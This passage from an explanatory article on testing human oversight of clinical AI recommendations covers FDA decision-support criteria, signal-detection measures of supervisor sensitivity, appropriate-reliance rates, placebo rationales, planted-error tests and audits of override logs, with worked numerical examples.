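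Software has to meet four criteria to fall outside device regulation. The fourth concerns the interface. As Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* gives it, the software must be intended to let a clinician "independently review the basis for the recommendations", so that she does not rely primarily on them when she diagnoses or treats a patient. (Software that analyses medical images fails another criterion, so no rationale could exempt the program that looks for nodules in chest X-rays.)

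The CITI Program, a research training provider, summarises what the FDA recommended in the 6 January version. The software or its labelling should describe the intended users and patients, the inputs the software needs, how its developers built and validated it, and its known limitations. Its output should also point out missing or unusual inputs. This could help a physician catch an error in an individual case, because a line such as "no potassium result available" gives her something to check.

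The FDA treats software for time-critical decisions differently. Under its 2022 guidance, such software failed the third criterion, on supporting a clinician's judgement. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that the FDA has moved the issue to the fourth criterion, because such software may not allow an independent review. The practical result is much the same. The FDA has not defined "time-critical". Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* quotes one of the FDA's examples of a regulated device, which predicts the risk of a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours, so the term is apparently not limited to decisions made in minutes.

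The FDA's reasoning fits the limited time available in the control room, since a rationale is no safeguard if nobody has time to check it. According to an article in the National Law Review, the agency will also consider how automated the software is. A product that fails the criterion isn't banned, but its maker has to follow the rules for medical devices, which can include showing the FDA evidence before selling it.

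Human review therefore leaves a high-risk system high-risk under the Commission's draft, while in the United States the possibility of review can take software out of device regulation. The American approach encourages suppliers to make their software easy to review, which is useful if physicians can really check what they see, but it also encourages displays that only look checkable.

### Sensitivity and bias

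Neither Article 14 nor the FDA's fourth criterion specifies what share of wrong recommendations a supervisor must catch. A hospital that wants such a figure has to set its own target and measure whether supervisors meet it. That measurement always starts with the hit rate and the correct rejection rate, along with the number of recommendations used to calculate each.

In the opening example of 100 recommendations, a new rationale lowered the supervisor's sensitivity, *d′*, and moved her criterion, *c*, further towards agreement. The table shows how to calculate both.

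| Step | Recommendation only | With a rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted, *H* | 70/75 = 93.3% | 72/75 = 96% |
| Wrong recommendations accepted, *F* | 15/25 = 60% | 20/25 = 80% |
| *z*(*H*) | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| *z*(*F*) | 0.25 | 0.84 |
| *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) | 1.25 | 0.91 |
| *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)] | −0.88 | −1.30 |

A spreadsheet can calculate *z* with its inverse-normal function. A *d′* of 1.25 means that if the supervisor were given one right and one wrong recommendation and asked which is which, she would choose correctly about 81% of the time. With a *d′* of 0.91, she would be correct about 74% of the time.

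Whether her leaning is a problem depends on what the mistakes cost. The formula for the best criterion in the vehicle experiment counted both kinds as equally bad. If accepting an error does *r* times as much harm as rejecting good advice, and *p* is again the share of right recommendations, it becomes

*c** = (1/*d′*) × ln[*r*(1 − *p*)/*p*].

With equal harms and a *d′* of 0.91, this gives a best value of −1.21, so her −1.30 is almost ideal. If accepting a wrong recommendation does three times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the best value is 0. She would then accept about 68% of the right recommendations and reject about 68% of the wrong ones. If each needless rejection counts as one unit of harm, the total would fall from 63 units per hundred recommendations to about 49.

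Training or a reminder of the stakes might change her leaning, but restoring the lost sensitivity would require better evidence on the screen or more time to use it. A hospital that measured only overall accuracy could not tell which of these problems it had.

The calculation fails if a supervisor accepts every right recommendation, because *z* of 100% is infinite. The usual fix is to add 0.5 to the number accepted and 1 to the total, for both right and wrong recommendations, so that 75 of 75 becomes 75.5 of 76, or 99.3%. The formulas also assume that the supervisor's impressions of right and wrong recommendations follow two normal curves of equal width, so the two raw rates should always appear next to *d′*.

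One supervisor and 100 recommendations per version are also far too few. The fall in *d′* is 0.34, but its margin of error is about ±1.0. A test would need roughly 1,800 recommendations with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of this size. Detecting the halved correct rejection rate would take only about 80 wrong recommendations with each version, or 320 recommendations for each version if a quarter are wrong. These figures are minimums, because decisions by the same person resemble each other and so carry less information than independent ones.

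### Measures of appropriate reliance

A low correct rejection rate can mean that the supervisor could not have found the right answer, or that the AI talked her out of it. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, separate these cases by recording her answer before she sees the recommendation. They calculate two rates:

- Relative AI reliance: of the cases where she was wrong at first and the AI was right, the share where she switched to the right answer.
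- Relative self-reliance: of the cases where she was right at first and the AI was wrong, the share where she kept her answer.

Suppose the supervisor in the example gives her own answer first each time. Her first answer is right in 60 of the 75 cases where the AI is right, and in 15 of the 25 where it is wrong. She never changes an answer that matches the AI's.

| | Recommendation only | With a rationale |
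|---|---|---|
| Wrong at first, AI right: switched | 10 of 15 (67%) | 12 of 15 (80%) |
| Right at first, AI wrong: kept her answer | 10 of 15 (67%) | 5 of 15 (33%) |

With the rationale, she accepts 20 wrong recommendations. In ten of these cases, she had made the same mistake herself, so resisting the AI more would not have helped. In the other ten, she had the right answer and gave it up. That happened in only five cases before the rationale was added, and the increase accounts for all of the extra harm.

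These measures require people to answer before they see the AI's recommendation, which changes the behaviour being measured. Someone who has already committed to a diagnosis may resist the AI more than she would in ordinary work, where the recommendation appears immediately. The test would then make the interface look safer than it is. Researchers can avoid this by having a comparable group work without the AI, but they then learn only how often people gave up right answers on average and cannot identify individual cases.

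### The ideal decision-maker

These rates don't show how well anyone could have done with the information on the screen. A supervisor who catches 20% of errors may be using a good display badly, or using a display that contains almost no sign of the other 80%. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu, Hullman and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by comparing people with an idealised decision-maker who has the same information, knows how it relates to the truth, and always makes the best choice.

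Suppose that comparing each rationale with the patient's record would sort the 100 recommendations as follows.

| Result of the comparison | Right recommendations | Wrong recommendations | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale matches the record | 70 | 10 | Accept |
| Rationale conflicts with the record | 5 | 15 | Reject |

The ideal decision-maker accepts the 80 that match and rejects the 20 that conflict, which gives 70 + 15 = 85 right decisions. Accepting everything gives 75. The comparison can therefore add at most ten right decisions per hundred, and a designer can calculate this limit from past cases before recruiting participants. If the ideal decision-maker gained nothing from a rationale, its content could not improve a supervisor's decisions either.

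The supervisor made 77 right decisions, eight fewer than the ideal. To explain the gap, Guo and colleagues calculate the best someone could do while agreeing with the AI as often as she did, which was 92 times. That person would accept all 80 matching recommendations and 12 of the conflicting ones, and would make 79 right decisions on average. So six of the eight lost decisions come from agreeing too often, and two come from misjudging which recommendations to reject.

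This split suggests what to change. Highlighting the line in the record that conflicts with the rationale would help a supervisor who rejects the wrong cases. A supervisor who agrees too often may need fewer distractions, higher stakes or a less persuasive rationale.

The method depends on a good model of what the screen shows. A display with only two categories is easy to model, but reducing a paragraph of prose next to a scan to a few groups loses information, which makes the calculated benchmark too low. A physician can also beat the benchmark by using something that isn't on the screen, such as how the patient looks. That would be a good result and a reason to record what she knew.

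### What to compare

A test of a rationale needs a comparison group that sees the same recommendations without the rationale. If the only comparison group has no AI, the test combines the effects of the recommendation and the rationale, and a useful recommendation can hide the harm done by its rationale. A group without AI is still worth including because it shows how often people would have been right without the AI's wrong advice.

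A third group should see a placebo, a rationale that looks like the real one but gives no specific information about the case. For a sepsis warning, it might read, "The system compared this patient's vital signs and laboratory results with patterns in previous records." The placebo should match the real rationale in length, tone and position, since longer or more confident wording could affect people by itself.

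Imagine these results.

| Display | Wrong recommendations rejected |
|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 40% |
| With a placebo | 20% |
| With the real rationale | 40% |

Without the placebo group, the hospital would conclude that the rationale had no effect. With it, the hospital can see that two effects cancel out, because the presence of an explanation makes people less critical and the content of the real one offsets this. A designer could then try to keep the content but present it less reassuringly, for instance as a list of values to confirm. If the real rationale did no better than the placebo, its content would not be helping staff catch errors, even if they liked it.

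### Planting errors

To measure a correct rejection rate, testers need recommendations they know are wrong. The best source is the system's own past mistakes, replayed in a simulation so that no patient is at risk. A design team that invents errors is likely to choose ones its display was built to reveal. The set should include some errors that the rationale doesn't reveal, such as a recommendation that conflicts with an allergy nobody entered. It should also include correct recommendations with harmless flaws in their rationales, or people will learn to reject any recommendation whose rationale looks flawed.

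The error rate in a test matters as much as the type of error. Tatasciore and colleagues made their Recommender 75% reliable partly to get enough data for statistical analysis, which is sensible in a laboratory. They also cite theories of supervisory monitoring in which people attend more to information they expect to be valuable. Frequent errors give people more reason to check the recommendations, so a test with many errors will probably overstate how well people catch them in real use.

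Testing at a realistic error rate requires many cases. If the system is wrong once in 50 cases, it takes 4,000 cases with each version to produce the 80 wrong recommendations needed to detect a halved correct rejection rate. Spreading the cases over many people keeps the rate realistic without exhausting anyone. Forty physicians could each review 100 cases and meet two errors on average. Two errors are too few to judge an individual physician, but the group's combined results can still show whether the interface works.

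Even a perfect result is weaker than it looks. Suppose reviewers catch all 60 planted errors. If their true miss rate is *m*, and the errors are independent, the chance of this is (1 − *m*)^60. Setting it equal to 5% gives

*m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%.

A miss rate of almost 5% is therefore still compatible with the result at the usual 95% confidence level. Dividing three by the number of planted errors gives roughly this upper limit.

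| Planted errors, none missed | The true miss rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

If a system makes 100,000 recommendations a year and 2% are wrong, a miss rate of 4.9% would let through almost 100 errors a year. If reviewers miss one of the 60, the upper limit rises to 7.7%. Showing the same ten errors to six reviewers also produces 60 decisions, but it tests only ten errors, so it is much weaker evidence about errors in general.

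### Real users and deadlines

The participants should be the people who will use the system, and they should have their usual workload during the test. A nurse who can give each alert her full attention in a quiet room may be interrupted halfway through one on a ward. The simulation should therefore include other tasks, interruptions and the real deadline. If an operator recognises that a recommendation to close a valve is wrong but rejects it only after the valve has closed, the test should count that as a miss.

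Several test sessions over a few weeks are better than one, because people may get used to a display and stop reading it. Participants will probably know that the test includes errors, which makes them more alert than usual. Airports avoid this problem by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of ordinary bags during normal shifts. A hospital could insert false recommendations in a similar way only if the software withdrew them before anyone acted on them, and the risk would often outweigh the benefit.

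Before the test, the team should also decide how much worse it is to accept a wrong recommendation than to reject a correct one, and what result would stop the launch. Otherwise they will be tempted to choose the measure that makes the new interface look best.

### Override logs after launch

Once the system is in use, the hospital can record each recommendation, what the screen showed, the supervisor's response and how long that response took. Article 13 requires providers to describe, where relevant, how deployers can collect and interpret the system's logs. The log should also record the software version, because an update can change the recommendations and their rationales.

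The share of recommendations that supervisors override doesn't measure how carefully they check, and neither do the approval rates of coding agents' users. To measure that, the hospital needs independent experts to review a random sample of cases without seeing what the AI recommended or what the supervisor did. Suppose a log contains 10,000 recommendations, and the experts review 200 cases in which supervisors accepted the recommendation and 200 in which they overrode it.

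| Supervisor's response | Recommendations in the log | Wrong in the sample | Estimated wrong in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 9,600 | 4 of 200 (2%) | 192 |
| Overridden | 400 | 120 of 200 (60%) | 240 |

Supervisors apparently caught 240 of about 432 errors, a correct rejection rate of 56%. They also rejected 160 correct recommendations, so their hit rate was about 98%.

The 56% is very uncertain because it depends on only four errors in the sample of accepted cases. The true share of errors among all accepted cases could be between about 0.5% and 5%, which puts the correct rejection rate between roughly 33% and 82%. If the experts reviewed 1,000 accepted cases and again found 2% wrong, that range would narrow to 45% to 67%. They should therefore spend most of their time reviewing recommendations that supervisors accepted, even though the overrides look more interesting.
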